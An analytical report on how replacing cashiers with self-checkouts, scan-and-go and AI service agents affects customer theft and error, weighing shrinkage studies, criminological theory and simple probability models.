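# How removing human staff changes cheating and manipulation by customers of automated and AI services

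## What staff did at the counter and what goes when they leave

Self-service moves work from a company's staff to its customers and machines. Grocery clerks used to measure and pack each item on a customer's list. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly, where customers picked packaged goods off the shelves themselves but still paid a cashier. Self-checkout machines reached American shops in 1992, and *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2024) cites an industry measure by which 96% of the country's grocery stores now offer them. More recently, companies have begun to let AI systems handle refunds, discounts and bookings. Each step removes an employee who stood between the customer and the goods or money, and some customers then take things, lie or bargain in ways they would not try with a person. This report is about those customers rather than outside hackers, who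 are a separate problem.

The systems differ in how much of the employee's role they remove. At a fixed self-checkout, customers scan and pay for their own goods at a till in the shop. With scan-and-go, customers scan goods as they pick them up, using a shop's handset or their own phone. An AI service agent is a language-model system that deals with customers and can itself act for the company, for example by issuing a refund. Shrinkage is stock lost through theft, error or waste, and retailers usually report it as a share of sales.

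### The same basket at two tills

When a customer brings a bottle of wine, a bag of loose grapes and a €2.50 piece of cheese to a staffed till, the cashier scans the wine and glances at the customer's face to judge their age, weighs the grapes and keys in their code, then scans the cheese. There is also a drill for checking the rest of the trolley, which one of the 22 current and former American cashiers whom Moradi and colleagues interviewed knew as BOB ("bottom of the basket") and LISA ("look inside" for all items). The customer stands in a narrow lane, within arm's reach of the cashier, until they have paid.

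When a customer takes wine, grapes and cheese to a fixed self-checkout, only the wine gives an employee a reason to look at them, because the machine stops until an attendant checks their age. The customer weighs the grapes and chooses a product from a menu on the screen, then either scans the cheese or leaves it unscanned, pays and goes.

| What the cashier did | What happens to the job at a fixed self-checkout |
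|---|---|
| Recorded the goods | Passes to the customer, with a scale under the bags as a check |
| Witnessed the customer | Thins out: one attendant watches several tills, and cameras record |
| Noticed oddities | The machine takes the part it can measure; much of the rest disappears |
| Used discretion | Stays with the attendant, who usually arrives after something has gone wrong |
| Remembered repeat offenders | Passes to face recognition in some shops, and lapses in others |
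| Called for help | The machine takes over, with an alert |
| Was a person the customer would have to deceive | Disappears, unless the attendant comes over |

The scale is fairly good at detecting unscanned cheese in the bag, but it can't detect cheese left in the trolley. Customers also choose which product the machine charges them for when they weigh loose produce. In 2012 an Australian supermarket chain found that it had sold more carrots than it had in stock. *Supermarket Self-Checkouts and Retail Theft* (Taylor, 2016) reports that over 1,000 self-checkout transactions in a single week had each included more than three one-kilogram bags of carrots, and that one shopper at an English supermarket scanned 18 bags and seemingly nothing else. Shoppers were passing off grapes and cherries as carrots, which a cashier handling the fruit would have noticed. Newer tills with cameras can compare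 the item scanned with the item put in the bag, so this gap is narrowing in shops that pay for the equipment.

A cashier's memory of customers is harder to replace. In *Those Who Discourage Crime*, the criminologist Marcus Felson argues that anyone who can recognise a person or find out their name has a "handle" on them, and that people escape this control by breaking rules where nobody knows them. A cashier who has served a customer for years has such a handle. Face recognition can identify a known shoplifter, but it does not give ordinary regulars anyone to feel ashamed in front of. Managers also caused some of this loss. In Data & Society's *AI in Context* (2019), cashiers in Los Angeles said they valued knowing their customers but often had no time to talk to them, because managers wanted the queue to move.

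Shops tend to advise staff to report suspected theft rather than intervene, partly because the customer may be armed, so attendants find indirect ways to use their discretion. A manager at a health-food shop told Moradi and colleagues that when customers walk out on an unpaid bill, staff run after them and say the card didn't go through. The customers come back and pay, and the manager never learns whether they meant to leave without paying. A big-box worker described asking suspects so many friendly questions that some abandon a full cart and leave. Both tactics work by showing customers that a person has noticed, without accusing them.

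### Guardianship

Criminologists call the presence of someone able and willing to step in "guardianship". The term comes from routine activity theory, which holds that crimes happen where a motivated offender meets a suitable target out of sight of others. A guardian can prevent a crime without knowing it. In *On preventive guardianship*, Elffers (2023) describes a thief who is eyeing a bicycle when a neighbour comes out of the front door to go to work. The thief, afraid of being seen, walks round the block. Elffers adds that disapproval from people who matter to the offender may count for more than legal punishment.

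On this account, a cashier who notices nothing still protects the stock. But the evidence is mostly about burglary. Streets where more people are visibly present have lower burglary rates, and Elffers concedes that much less is known about other crimes. Other shoppers are also guardians in Elffers's sense, and a self-checkout area is usually full of them, so removing the cashier weakens guardianship but does not eliminate it.

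How much guardianship weakens depends on what the remaining employee has to look after. Felson ranks people by how specific their responsibility is. A clerk assigned to mind the jewellery cabinet is a stronger guardian than a back-office accountant who happens to walk past it, and the accountant is stronger than a passing customer. A self-checkout attendant still has an assigned job, but it covers a whole area and several strangers at once, most of whom want help. *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout* (2011), a study for ECR Retail Loss, an industry group concerned with missing stock, surveyed 955 attendants at six British retailers. Of those minding four tills, 54% said they could monitor them effectively, compared with 37% of those minding six and 18% of those minding eight or more. These are the attendants' own judgements, and the retailers helped choose whom to ask.

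Scan-and-go makes supervision harder still. At a fixed self-checkout, the attendant normally has a clear view of every machine and is responsible for a set area. When customers scan items in the aisles, that area becomes the whole shop. An employee at a supermarket owned by the American chain Kroger told Data & Society that staff had to use an imprecise location signal to find customers who needed help, and that the customers had often moved on by the time staff arrived. A customer using an AI service agent may be at home, where no employee or other shopper can see them.

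A company can also keep staff but move them out of customers' sight. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to charge shoppers as they leave. According to a news report that Moradi and colleagues cite, about 1,000 workers in India manually reviewed roughly 70% of its transactions in 2022. Amazon disputes this and describes the work as ordinary labelling of data for AI. If the report is right, people still checked purchases but customers could no longer see them, which may affect behaviour differently from removing the checks altogether.

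### A simple choice model

A little algebra keeps them apart. It follows the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, who assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from the other things they could do with their time and resources. Applied to the till, a customer takes an item if

v > pF + s

where v is what the item is worth to the customer, p is the chance that someone challenges them, F is what a challenge would cost them (a scene, a ban from the shop, a fine), and s is the discomfort they feel even if nobody notices. Part of s is guilt. Part is image cost, the discomfort of being seen, or suspected, as dishonest by another person, which experiments can try to separate from guilt.

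Let the item be the €2.50 cheese, and let F be €40 throughout. The other numbers are invented as well.

| | p | pF | s | pF + s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With staff | 5% | €2.00 | €2.00 | €4.00 | Customer pays |
| Without staff | 1% | €0.40 | €0.50 | €0.90 | Customer takes it |
| Only p falls | 1% | €0.40 | €2.00 | €2.40 | Customer takes it, just |
| Only s falls | 5% | €2.00 | €0.50 | €2.50 | Customer pays, just |

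With staff present, taking the cheese costs the customer the equivalent of €4, which is more than it is worth. Without them it costs 90 cents. Of the €3.10 difference, €1.60 comes from the lower chance of a challenge and €1.50 from the lower discomfort, and either change alone would bring the customer to the point of taking it. A shop that installs better cameras is trying to raise p, the chance of a challenge. If the discomfort s stays at 50 cents, the shop must get p back up to 5% to stop this customer. Leaving p at 1% and raising the penalty F to €200 gives the same result in the calculation, but it may not in a real shop. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to a change in the punishment, whereas multiplying p by F treats the same proportional change in either as equivalent.

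The price of the cheese, at least, is realistic. Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, found in 2026 that the average missed scan, an item that leaves with the customer unscanned by accident or on purpose, costs a retailer €2.50. He put the average walkaway, in which a customer leaves without completing payment, at €88. According to the formula, a customer with €88 at stake should walk past a cashier with the whole basket, since €88 is far more than €4. Most people don't, so F and s must both grow with the amount at stake. The model is safer to use for working out which term a given change affects than for forecasting how many people will steal.

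It also leaves out how easy the act is, which ECR Retail Loss lists with risk, reward and punishment as things an offender weighs. F is probably lower at a self-checkout than at a staffed till because the customer can claim to have made a mistake. "I thought I had scanned that" is hard to disprove, and retailers in that study had secured very few convictions. Excuses can also lower s, as when a customer who has struggled to scan a barcode for two minutes decides that any loss is the shop's own fault.

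Some customers do not weigh up whether to cheat, so the model does not describe their behaviour. They may make an honest error, such as forgetting the water under the trolley or picking the wrong kind of tomato on the screen, or they may scan everything out of habit and never consider doing otherwise. The model best fits opportunism, in which someone who came in meaning to pay takes or misstates something because the chance is there. In organised fraud, people plan the taking, usually for profit and often with others. A bookkeeper and cashier told Moradi and colleagues about pairs in which one person deliberately sets off an alert at one till so that the attendant turns away from their partner.

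Taylor separates professionals from opportunists by asking whether the person would steal some other way if self-checkout did not exist. Professionals would, so the machine mostly gives them a new method. Taylor thinks opportunists mostly would not, so theirs are the thefts that removing cashiers could plausibly add. Taylor notes that the surveys behind this view came from money-saving websites looking for publicity. Shops also often cannot tell at the till whether someone is an opportunist or has made a mistake.

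### Losses that staff cause

Cashiers also cause some stock loss. ECR Retail Loss averaged several surveys of the time and attributed 35% of shrinkage to outside thieves and 33% to employees, with the rest due to process failures and fraud between companies. Some of the employee losses happen at the till through sweethearting. *Service Sweethearting* (Brady, Voorhees and Brusco, 2012) defines this as frontline workers giving unauthorised free or discounted goods and services to customers who collude with them. A supermarket cashier might, for example, pass a friend's steak around the scanner.

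Sweethearting, in which employees give customers unauthorised discounts or free goods, appears to be common. Brady and colleagues gathered data from 171 service employees and 610 of their customers, and Michigan State University, where co-author Voorhees worked, reported that 67% of respondents had taken part in the previous two months. Many of the employees mentioned getting better tips in return, or similar favours at the customer's own workplace. The university's announcement applied the result to nearly 70% of the nation's service employees, which the data don't support, because the respondents included customers and came from restaurants, hotels, car washes and cable companies as well as shops. Sweethearting needs an employee, so removing the employee from the transaction prevents this kind of loss, but it also gives customers opportunities to cheat on their own.

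Cashiers also make mistakes. An American supermarket company with about 60 stores gave ECR Retail Loss a year of data from a system that used cameras, till records and human reviewers to catch unscanned items. The system found nearly 30,000 unscanned items among more than 425 million at staffed tills (0.007%), and 554 among some 23 million at self-checkouts (0.002%). Staff were three times as likely as customers to miss an item, mostly because of faulty barcodes and inattention. ECR Retail Loss suggested that customers took more care because the task was new to them and they were afraid of looking dishonest.

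That comparison covers one company and one kind of loss. It leaves out customers who scan items and then leave without paying, and those who weigh grapes as carrots to pay less. The count for customers also looks very low beside Hopkins's more recent finding of missed scans in 1% to 4.8% of self-checkout transactions, so either the older system missed many cases or customers have changed since. *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss* (Beck, 2011) used retailer case studies and a staff survey from the same period, and concluded that self-checkout then had little effect on shrinkage. Customers could still have been stealing more if the shops were losing less through their own staff.

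## How much more is lost at unstaffed tills

A newer study, which Matt Hopkins published for ECR Retail Loss in June 2026, suggests the opposite. It covered 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion, from eleven countries including Britain, Germany, Turkey and the United States. According to the University of Leicester, shops' losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after they introduced self-checkout, and customers now use the machines for 54% of transactions in shops that have them. The Grocer, a trade magazine, reports that losses were 33% higher in shops with self-checkout than in shops without it.

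Adrian Beck, who wrote the 2011 paper, used 0.67% of sales as the average grocer's shrinkage in ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018). Retailers often give this rate as 67 basis points, or hundredths of one per cent. At that rate, a supermarket with sales of €20 million a year would lose €134,000 of stock. A 22% rise in shrinkage would add about €29,000 and a 33% rise about €44,000, before subtracting what the shop saves in wages.

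The Grocer mistakenly described the 22% as a rise in loss through theft. The university's figure covers store losses of every kind, and retailers' estimates of how much self-checkout loss is deliberate range from 6% to 80%.

The 22% is measured against the shops' own past and the 33% against other shops, which Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) calls comparable. The article also says the effect varies widely with the retailer, the type of shop and its customers, so an average over 39 companies may be a poor guide to any one of them.

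### What goes missing per thousand transactions

Hopkins also gathered estimates of missed scans, walkaways and wrong-item entries at the machines themselves. In a wrong-item entry, a customer picks the wrong product from the on-screen menu.

| | Incidents per 1,000 transactions | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scans | 10 to 48 | €2.50 | €25 to €120 |
| Wrong-item entries | about 2 | €1.50 | about €3 |
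| Walkaways | far fewer than missed scans | €88 | €88 for each one |

One walkaway costs as much as 35 missed scans, so walkaways would match missed scans in total cost if they happened between once in 3,500 and once in 730 transactions. Few attendants would notice a pattern in events that rare.

Some retailers think walkaways have already reached that level. Eighteen retailers answered a questionnaire for ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem*, published in November 2025, and the few that measured walkaways typically put them at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales. If the average self-checkout basket is worth €20 (an assumption), that comes to €60 to €140 per 1,000 transactions, about as much as missed scans or more. Some of the 18 also put walkaways at 20% to 30% of all their self-checkout losses. If both estimates held at the same company, its total self-checkout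 losses would be at least 1% of its self-checkout sales. Several of the retailers admitted they had no reliable data, so the two estimates may not be consistent.

The figure for wrong-item entries is probably too low, because the till record looks complete when a customer enters grapes as carrots. Beck found in 2018 that monitoring systems then on sale mostly missed such switches and rarely caught goods left in the trolley.

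### Beck's estimates from 2018

By 2018 Beck had changed position and, using data from 13 British, mainland European and American retailers, called it incorrect to assume that fixed self-checkouts cause no extra loss. The earlier conclusion may have been right for its time, since customers were using the machines far more by 2018.

Four companies supplied shrinkage figures for their shops with and without self-checkout machines. At all four, losses were higher in the shops with the machines, by 33% to 147% at the three grocers and by 8% at the fourth company, which sold other goods. The fourth company had at most four machines in any shop, and a supervisor watched them closely.

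One of the grocers could also separate machines that weighed the customer's bag from machines that didn't. Compared with more than 1,800 shops without self-checkout, losses were 52% higher in the 740 shops whose machines had scales and 147% higher in the 32 shops whose machines had none. This is consistent with scales preventing some missed scans. But 32 shops is a small sample, and the chain may have left scales out of them for reasons that also affect theft there.

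Beck then looked at whether losses rose with use of the machines, starting with two years of figures for just over 2,000 shops at two retailers. Compared with shops where customers put a little over 30% of transactions through the machines, shops in the low 40s lost 5 basis points more, shops in the high 40s lost 7 more, and shops above 50% lost between 13 and 21 more. In another set of figures, from one retailer with over 2,500 shops, shops with one to three machines lost 21 basis points more than shops with none, and shops with seven to ten lost 53 more.

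Video came closest to measuring loss at the till itself. One company used software and human reviewers to compare what customers moved past the scanner with what the till recorded. A second company had observers watch every self-checkout transaction in 20 shops for a week. Unscanned goods came to 0.44% of self-checkout sales, weighted by company size. Beck put the combined sales in this data at €72 billion. Twenty shops can't have taken more than a small fraction of that in a week, so the estimate must depend mostly on the first company or on scaling up the second company's sample.

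Both companies in the video data had switched off the scales under the bags because of the number of alerts, which probably raised losses. But the video data left out other losses, because the observers could see only missed scans near the machine, not walkaways, wrong-item entries or items left at the bottom of the trolley.

If a shop loses 0.44% of what goes through the machines, each 1% of its sales that moves to them adds 0.44 basis points to its losses. Beck rounded this up to one basis point, to allow for what the cameras missed, and drew on the interviews and on personal experience in doing so. More than half of the rule is therefore judgement. For a shop at 50% use, the rule gives

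50 × 0.01% = 0.50% of sales,

and since 0.50 ÷ 0.67 is about 0.75, its shrinkage should be 75% above the average. At the supermarket with €20 million of sales, that is another €100,000 a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Extra loss in basis points | Rise on 0.67% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed scans on video, scaled to 50% use | 22 | 33% |
| Shops at 55–60% use, against shops in the low 30s | 21 | 31% |
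| Shops with 1–3 machines, against none | 21 | 31% |
| Shops with 7–10 machines, against none | 53 | 79% |
| Beck's rule at 50% use | 50 | 75% |

Most of these estimates are well below the rule, although the comparison by use fits it better than it first appears to. The low-use shops in that comparison already put about 30% of their transactions through self-checkout. Shops in the high 50s lost 21 basis points more, or about 0.8 basis points for each of the roughly 25 extra percentage points of use. If losses rose at the same rate from zero, a shop at 50% would lose an extra 42 basis points. But losses rose more slowly at the lower levels of use Beck could observe, so it's risky to assume the same rate down to zero.

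The rule may also count some self-checkout losses twice. Its 0.67% baseline is an average from a 2014 study of retailers, some of which may already have had self-checkouts. If so, the average already includes some of the losses that the rule adds to it.

Hopkins's newer figures allow a rough check of Beck's rule and the video rate. Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* reports that self-checkout handles 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales, because people with a full trolley tend to go to a cashier, so the average self-checkout basket is worth about 60% of the average basket at a staffed till. Applied to 41% of sales, Beck's rule predicts shrinkage 61% above the baseline and the video rate of 0.44 predicts 27%, while Hopkins found 33%.

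That favours the lower rate, but Hopkins's 33% is relative to whatever shops without machines lose today. If they lose about 1.2% of their sales, an extra 41 basis points would be a rise of a third, and the rule would fit.

### Whether losses have grown since then

Press reports on the 2026 study seem to disagree about whether losses have risen since 2018. The Grocer reported that self-checkout losses had probably risen as a share of total store sales. Convenience Store, another trade magazine, reported that total losses were no higher than in 2018, and took this as a sign that the industry was learning to manage the machines.

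Both can be true, because self-checkout losses are only part of a shop's total losses. Suppose a shop loses 0.44% of what goes through self-checkout in both years, while self-checkout grows from 20% to 41% of its sales. Self-checkout losses then rise from 0.09% of the shop's total sales to 0.18%, although customers are no more careless or dishonest than before. If the shop loses less elsewhere, for instance because fewer cashiers are letting friends take goods without paying, its total losses could stay the same.

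According to a newsletter by Dremin, the 2026 study found that self-checkout losses rose from 0.44% of self-checkout sales in 2018 to 0.46% now, and from 0.12% to 0.28% of all store sales. These figures don't fit with the others, though they would resolve the discrepancy if they were sound.

The 0.46% figure becomes 0.28% only if self-checkouts handle 61% of sales, but Neerman gives 41%. The newsletter's formula for loss by level of use would also put the total at more than five times the newsletter's own figure. It is fairly certain that self-checkouts handle a larger share of sales than they did in 2018, but it is still unclear whether shops lose more on each euro that passes through them.

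### Scan-and-go and the "4%" figure

Scan-and-go losses are harder to estimate because the result depends on how staff check the goods. For the 2018 study, five companies gave Beck data on 140 million scan-and-go trips. Staff had done partial audits on 12% of those trips, rescanning only some of the customer's goods. After subtracting items that customers had accidentally scanned twice, Beck estimated the loss at 0.31% of scan-and-go sales. One grocer also did full audits, rescanning all the goods of a randomly chosen one in 5,000 customers. These audits found errors in 43.4% of nearly 20,000 baskets, compared with 2.88% in the partial audits, so Beck raised the loss estimate to as much as 4.68%.

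The 4.68% looks like an extrapolation. Full audits found errors 15.1 times as often as partial ones, and 0.31% multiplied by 15.1 is 4.68%. This assumes that baskets with errors have the same average amount missing from the bill whichever kind of audit finds them, which seems unlikely. Someone who checks five items will probably catch a customer who left half the trolley unscanned, but miss one who forgot a single item. Partial audits therefore tend to pick out the worst baskets, and scaling up from those exaggerates the total, so it is safer to read 4.68% as a high estimate. Beck thought it was probably nearer the truth than 0.31%, but warned that it came from a single retailer.

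Beck's summary also gives scan-and-go a loss of 10.4 basis points for every 1% of use, which looks ten times worse than the rule for fixed self-checkouts. Part of the gap seems to come from how use is measured. A 4.68% loss on 1% of a shop's sales equals 4.68 basis points of its total sales. The figure rises to 10.4 if the 1% refers to transactions and the average scan-and-go basket is worth about 2.2 times the shop's overall average. That is plausible, since the trips in the data averaged about €43 and the system appeals to people doing a big shop.

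The much-quoted claim that shops lose 4% at self-checkouts also comes from scan-and-go data, published in a 2016 report by Beck and Hopkins, *Developments in Retail Mobile Scanning Technologies*. ESM Magazine's *Report Suggests Self Service Checkouts Encourage Petty Theft In Retail* describes 12 million shopping trips between December 2013 and February 2015, of which retailers audited one million in detail. Staff checked six million items and found nearly 850,000 that customers hadn't scanned, which the magazine gives as 4% of the value of the purchases. The magazine says the sample came from eight retailers in four countries, but ASIS International's *Crime of Opportunity* says it came from four major British retailers.

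The 4% is the value of goods that scan-and-go customers had not scanned when staff checked, as a share of scan-and-go sales. It counts unscanned goods whatever the reason, so it isn't a rate of theft, and it doesn't cover fixed self-checkouts. If scan-and-go takes 3% of a shop's sales, a 4% loss on those sales is 0.12% of the shop's total sales.

The 4% figure is puzzling even as a measure of scan-and-go. The 850,000 unscanned items are 14% of the six million, so either they were unusually cheap or the 4% is a share of everything in the baskets, including goods that nobody checked. Staff also found almost one unscanned item per audited trip, whereas the partial audits in the 2018 study found any error in fewer than three trips in 100. The retailers probably differed in whom they stopped and how thoroughly they looked, since customers can hardly have changed that much in a few years.

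### Whether the machines cause the losses

Retailers choose which shops get self-checkouts, and they have good reason to start with large, busy ones, which may have more theft because more people pass the shelves. Beck couldn't check that the shops were well matched or run a regression to allow for other differences between them. The comparison could instead understate the losses from self-checkouts if a chain keeps the machines out of shops that already have serious theft.

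In the UK Home Office's 2014 Commercial Victimisation Survey, 86% of supermarkets with self-service tills had suffered shoplifting, compared with 52% of those without, according to City, University of London. The gap could partly reflect the size of the shops. The survey figures also count a shop with one theft the same as a shop with a theft every day.

Suppose that the thefts a shop notices happen independently of each other and in proportion to its number of customers. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then

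1 − e^(−λ),

where λ is the number the shop would expect. A shop that expects 0.73 thefts has a 52% chance of at least one, and a shop that expects 1.97 has an 86% chance. The second shop needs only 2.7 times as many customers to produce this difference, with no change in how likely each of them is to steal. Supermarkets with self-checkouts in 2014 may well have been that much busier than those without.

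One of Beck's comparisons raises the same suspicion. A retailer's shops with scan-and-go had shrinkage 18% (0.14 percentage points) higher than its other shops, although customers used the system for less than 3% of transactions. If scan-and-go caused the whole difference, and its baskets were 2.2 times the average, its users left without paying for more than 2% of what they took. That is possible, but about seven times what the partial audits suggested. The retailer had few shops with the system, and ordinary differences between shops could explain the gap just as easily.

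Hopkins's 22% figure comes from following shops over time, which avoids this problem, but something else may have changed in the same year. Say a shop's shrinkage rises 22%, from 0.67% of sales to 0.82%, after it installs self-checkouts. If shrinkage at similar shops without self-checkouts rises from 0.67% to 0.74% over the same year, because prices or local crime have risen, then only 0.08 points of the 0.15-point increase are due to the machines, a rise of about 12%. A refit that brings in self-checkouts may also move the exit or the wine aisle, and a comparison with last year's figures can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the machines.

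Shrinkage is an imprecise measure. Retailers calculate it by counting their stock, often only once a year, and subtracting the result from the amount in their records. Missed scans at self-checkouts made up only 9.5% of the gap in Beck's video data. Honest customers can also make the records wrong. Someone who buys one tin of cat food in each of four flavours and scans the same tin four times has usually paid the right amount, but the shop will appear to have three extra tins of the scanned flavour and to be missing one of each of the others.

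Removing staff could also have caused some of the losses that start in the aisle, so these should not all be ignored. A person who hides a bottle of whisky in a coat still has to leave the shop, and may find that easier past a row of machines than past a cashier.

The video figure of 0.44% doesn't account for the stock that staffed tills also lose. A retailer replacing cashiers needs to know the difference between the two kinds of till, but Beck had no data on how much shops save when fewer cashiers are there to make mistakes or help their friends. Grabango, which sells checkout technology, compared the two using nearly 5,000 transactions, according to CSP Daily News' *Theft With Self-Checkout Amounts to 3.5% of Sales*. It found some loss in 6.7% of self-checkout transactions and 0.32% of those with a cashier, and put the value lost at 3.5% and 0.21% of sales, respectively.

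Grabango had a commercial interest in making existing self-checkouts look bad, and its sample was small. Even if cashiers had handled all 5,000 transactions, 0.32% would be only 16 of them, so a few more mistakes by cashiers would have changed the ratio a lot. In the American supermarket company's data from 2011, cashiers missed more items than customers did. Because the two comparisons give opposite results about which till loses more, they can't show how large the difference is.

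No peer-reviewed estimate appears to deal with these problems. Beck's 2011 article relied on case studies and a staff survey, and Taylor's work is about why customers steal at the machines. The evidence that losses rise is stronger than the evidence for how much they rise. Putting machines in the busiest shops could inflate comparisons between shops, but it would not by itself make losses rise in the year after installation, as Hopkins found they did. For a shop that puts about half its transactions through fixed self-checkouts, a reasonable working estimate is that shrinkage rises by a fifth to a third. Beck's 75% is probably too high.

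## Mistakes, excuses and deliberate theft at self-checkout

Only part of that rise is theft, and nobody has measured how much. A camera above a fixed self-checkout can record an item passing the scanner without being scanned, but the video may look the same whether the customer was distracted or covered the barcode on purpose, so ECR Retail Loss did not try to divide the missed scans in its 2018 video data into accidents and thefts.

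Retailers' estimates of the deliberate share probably range so widely, from 6% to 80%, because they treat doubtful cases differently. Suppose reviewers watch 100 missed scans. In six the customer plainly hides the barcode, in 20 the customer plainly makes a mistake, and the other 74 could be either. A retailer that counts only the obvious thefts will report 6%, while one that also counts the doubtful cases will report 80%. Office politics may also affect the estimates. One interviewee told ECR Retail Loss that the operations team could dismiss the figures because nobody had truly measured self-checkout losses.

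A shop can learn more from several missed scans by one customer than from a single one. Someone who misses 2% of items at random would miss all three steaks in a basket about eight times in a million. This assumes that each miss is independent, but a customer who forgets a bag with all three steaks under the trolley misses them together.

### How many errors an honest customer makes

If a customer gets each item wrong with the same chance p, and one slip doesn't make another more likely, a basket of n items contains at least one error with chance

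1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a shopper has a 2% chance of getting each item wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 18% for a basket of 10 items, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. Even a fairly careful person will usually get something wrong in a big weekly shop, so a supermarket that treated every faulty basket as theft would accuse most of the customers who buy that much at once.

Beck used a curve of this kind to estimate that a customer with 50 items has a 60% chance of making an error, and one with 100 items almost a 90% chance. Both figures come from the same formula with p at about 2%, so their agreement is not evidence that customers make errors at a steady rate. The full scan-and-go audits behind the curve are a better test of that.

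| Items in the basket | Baskets with an error | What a steady 2% per item predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 25.6% | 2.0% to 24.6% |
| 15 to 28 | 44% | 26.1% to 43.2% |
| 29 to 56 | 54.1% | 44.3% to 67.7% |
| 57 or more | 67.7% | 68.4% or more |

A constant error rate per item doesn't fit the data. Small baskets had more errors than that rate would produce even if they all held 14 items, and the largest baskets had fewer than it would produce. If the small baskets averaged eight items, shoppers got about 3.6% of those items wrong, compared with less than 2% in baskets of 57 or more.

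We would expect this if some customers make far more errors than others. Error-prone customers have often made an error by the tenth item, and their further errors don't add to the count of faulty baskets, while careful customers scan even large baskets correctly. But the error-prone customers could be thieves or just bad at scanning. The same pattern would appear if people tended to leave one item unscanned per trip, however many they bought.

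A British grocer gave Beck a list of 486,000 items that staff had found unscanned in a year of scan-and-go audits. The most common was the reusable carrier bag, though it made up only 1.5% of the list. Beck suggested that shoppers may think the bag is free, or that it should be because they are doing the scanning. The rest came from some 52,000 product lines, led by loose bananas and milk, and the average item was worth about €2.50. Professional thieves would be unlikely to choose bananas, but bananas are also among the things people buy most, so the list can't show whether customers leave them unscanned unusually often.

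### Errors in the customer's favour

Carelessness should lead customers to overpay as well as underpay, since a distracted person can scan the same item twice. In the partial audits, customers underpaid overall. Errors came to 0.52% of scan-and-go sales and retailers' net loss to 0.31%. Beck appears to have added both kinds of error to get 0.52%. If so, customers left roughly 0.4% unscanned and overcharged themselves by roughly 0.1%. If 0.52% covers only unscanned goods, the overcharge was 0.21%. At the three companies with usable data, 77% of errors, counted by item, were missed scans and 23% were double scans.

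Of every 100 errors, 23 were double scans and 77 were missed scans. If honest mistakes caused both equally often, 23 of the missed scans would be honest and the other 54, or 70%, would be deliberate.

That is probably too harsh on customers. Forgetting the water under the trolley can only lead to underpayment. A double scan also raises the total on the screen, which gives the customer a reason to correct it, and staff who recheck only a few items can easily miss it. A fairer baseline would be the same ratio among cashiers, who gain nothing from an error in either direction.

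So the imbalance may come more from customers correcting only the errors that cost them money than from stealing. An accidental missed scan can become dishonest if the customer later notices it and says nothing.

In *Groceries delivered by mistake*, Tobol, Siniver and Yaniv (2025) tested how often customers report an item delivered by mistake. They added a $10 jar of coffee to grocery deliveries from a family-run supermarket in Tel Aviv and analysed 622 deliveries, all to women, because too few men had ordered. Only 17% of the customers rang to report the jar, and they took ten and a half hours on average. The share who rang was 49% among customers who had picked out their groceries in the shop and left them with the delivery manager, 26% among those who had ordered by phone and 10% among those who had used the app.

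The gap between shop and app narrowed from 39 percentage points to 29 after adjusting for how long each woman had been a customer, how often she ordered and how much she spent. Tobol and colleagues attribute the gap to embarrassment, since a customer who has dealt with the manager face to face may have to do so again. But the customers chose how to order, and those who came in may already have been more honest. They had also handled every item themselves and would know that the coffee wasn't theirs, whereas an app user might think it was a free gift. Only 39 women ordered by phone, so the 26% figure represents ten people.

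Contact with staff doesn't make every customer honest. Tobol and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which café and restaurant customers received too much change. In one, 63.5% returned the excess, compared with 33.3% in the other.

### Four kinds of "swiper"

Taylor uses the term SWIPERS ("Seemingly Well-Intentioned Patrons Engaging in Routine Shoplifting") for people who steal at self-checkouts but don't seem to be thieves, and divides them into four groups by motive.

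Accidental swipers take something by mistake and may never find out. Taylor's example is a newspaper obituaries editor who left a Waitrose supermarket with a trolley of unpaid groceries, blamed the new self-scanning system, and went back to pay after the shop got in touch.

Switching swipers pay too little, for instance by swapping labels or choosing a small salad box on the screen after filling a large one. Because they pay something, they tend to see this as cheating rather than stealing.

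Compensating swipers think the shop owes them something for the wait, for doing the cashier's work or for the jobs the machines replaced. Frustrated swipers arrive intending to pay but take the item without paying when the machine makes checkout difficult.

These categories describe reasons for taking things more than types of people, and Taylor accepts that customers move between them. Accidental swipers don't intend to take anything, so they fit poorly in a list of shoplifters. Taylor based the typology on news stories and publicity surveys, so it doesn't show how many customers belong in each group. Taylor (2018), in *COPS and Robbers*, excludes people who steal for the thrill, because they don't enter the shop with good intentions.

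### Where the excuses come from

Most of the swipers justify what they did. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described such justifications in 1957, in a theory of juvenile delinquency. They argued that delinquents mostly share everyone else's idea of right and wrong, and can break the rules only after finding a reason why the rules don't apply this time. They called these reasons "techniques of neutralization" and listed five.

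| Technique | What a customer at the till might think |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | "It wouldn't scan." |
| Denying the injury | "They'll never miss €2.50." |
| Denying the victim | "They got rid of the cashiers, so they deserve it." |
| Condemning the accusers | "With their prices, who's the thief?" |
| Appealing to a higher loyalty | "My children have to eat." |

Faulty machines let customers deny responsibility for not paying, and faults are common. In a survey of 1,017 British adults that Taylor cites, 83% were annoyed by the "unexpected item in bagging area" message, 73% by staff who were slow to respond and 60% by barcodes that wouldn't scan. At a staffed till, the cashier types in the number when a barcode won't scan, so the customer can't use the fault as an excuse.

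Without a cashier, customers can also more easily deny the injury and the victim, because no one at the till seems to lose anything. Some also feel entitled to payment for scanning their own shopping, but the work is worth little. Taylor quotes an estimate from the technology company IBM that checking out $100 of shopping costs a shop $1. By that measure, scanning a €40 basket is worth 40 cents, so a customer who takes a €2.50 piece of cheese as wages has taken about six times the value of the work.

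Switching, such as paying the price of carrots for a bag of grapes, also fits a theory that Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed in 2008. They suggested that people cheat enough to profit but little enough to go on thinking of themselves as honest. The theory has had a mixed record since. In 2018 a group of laboratories failed to reproduce one of the original experiments, in which recalling the Ten Commandments had reduced cheating.

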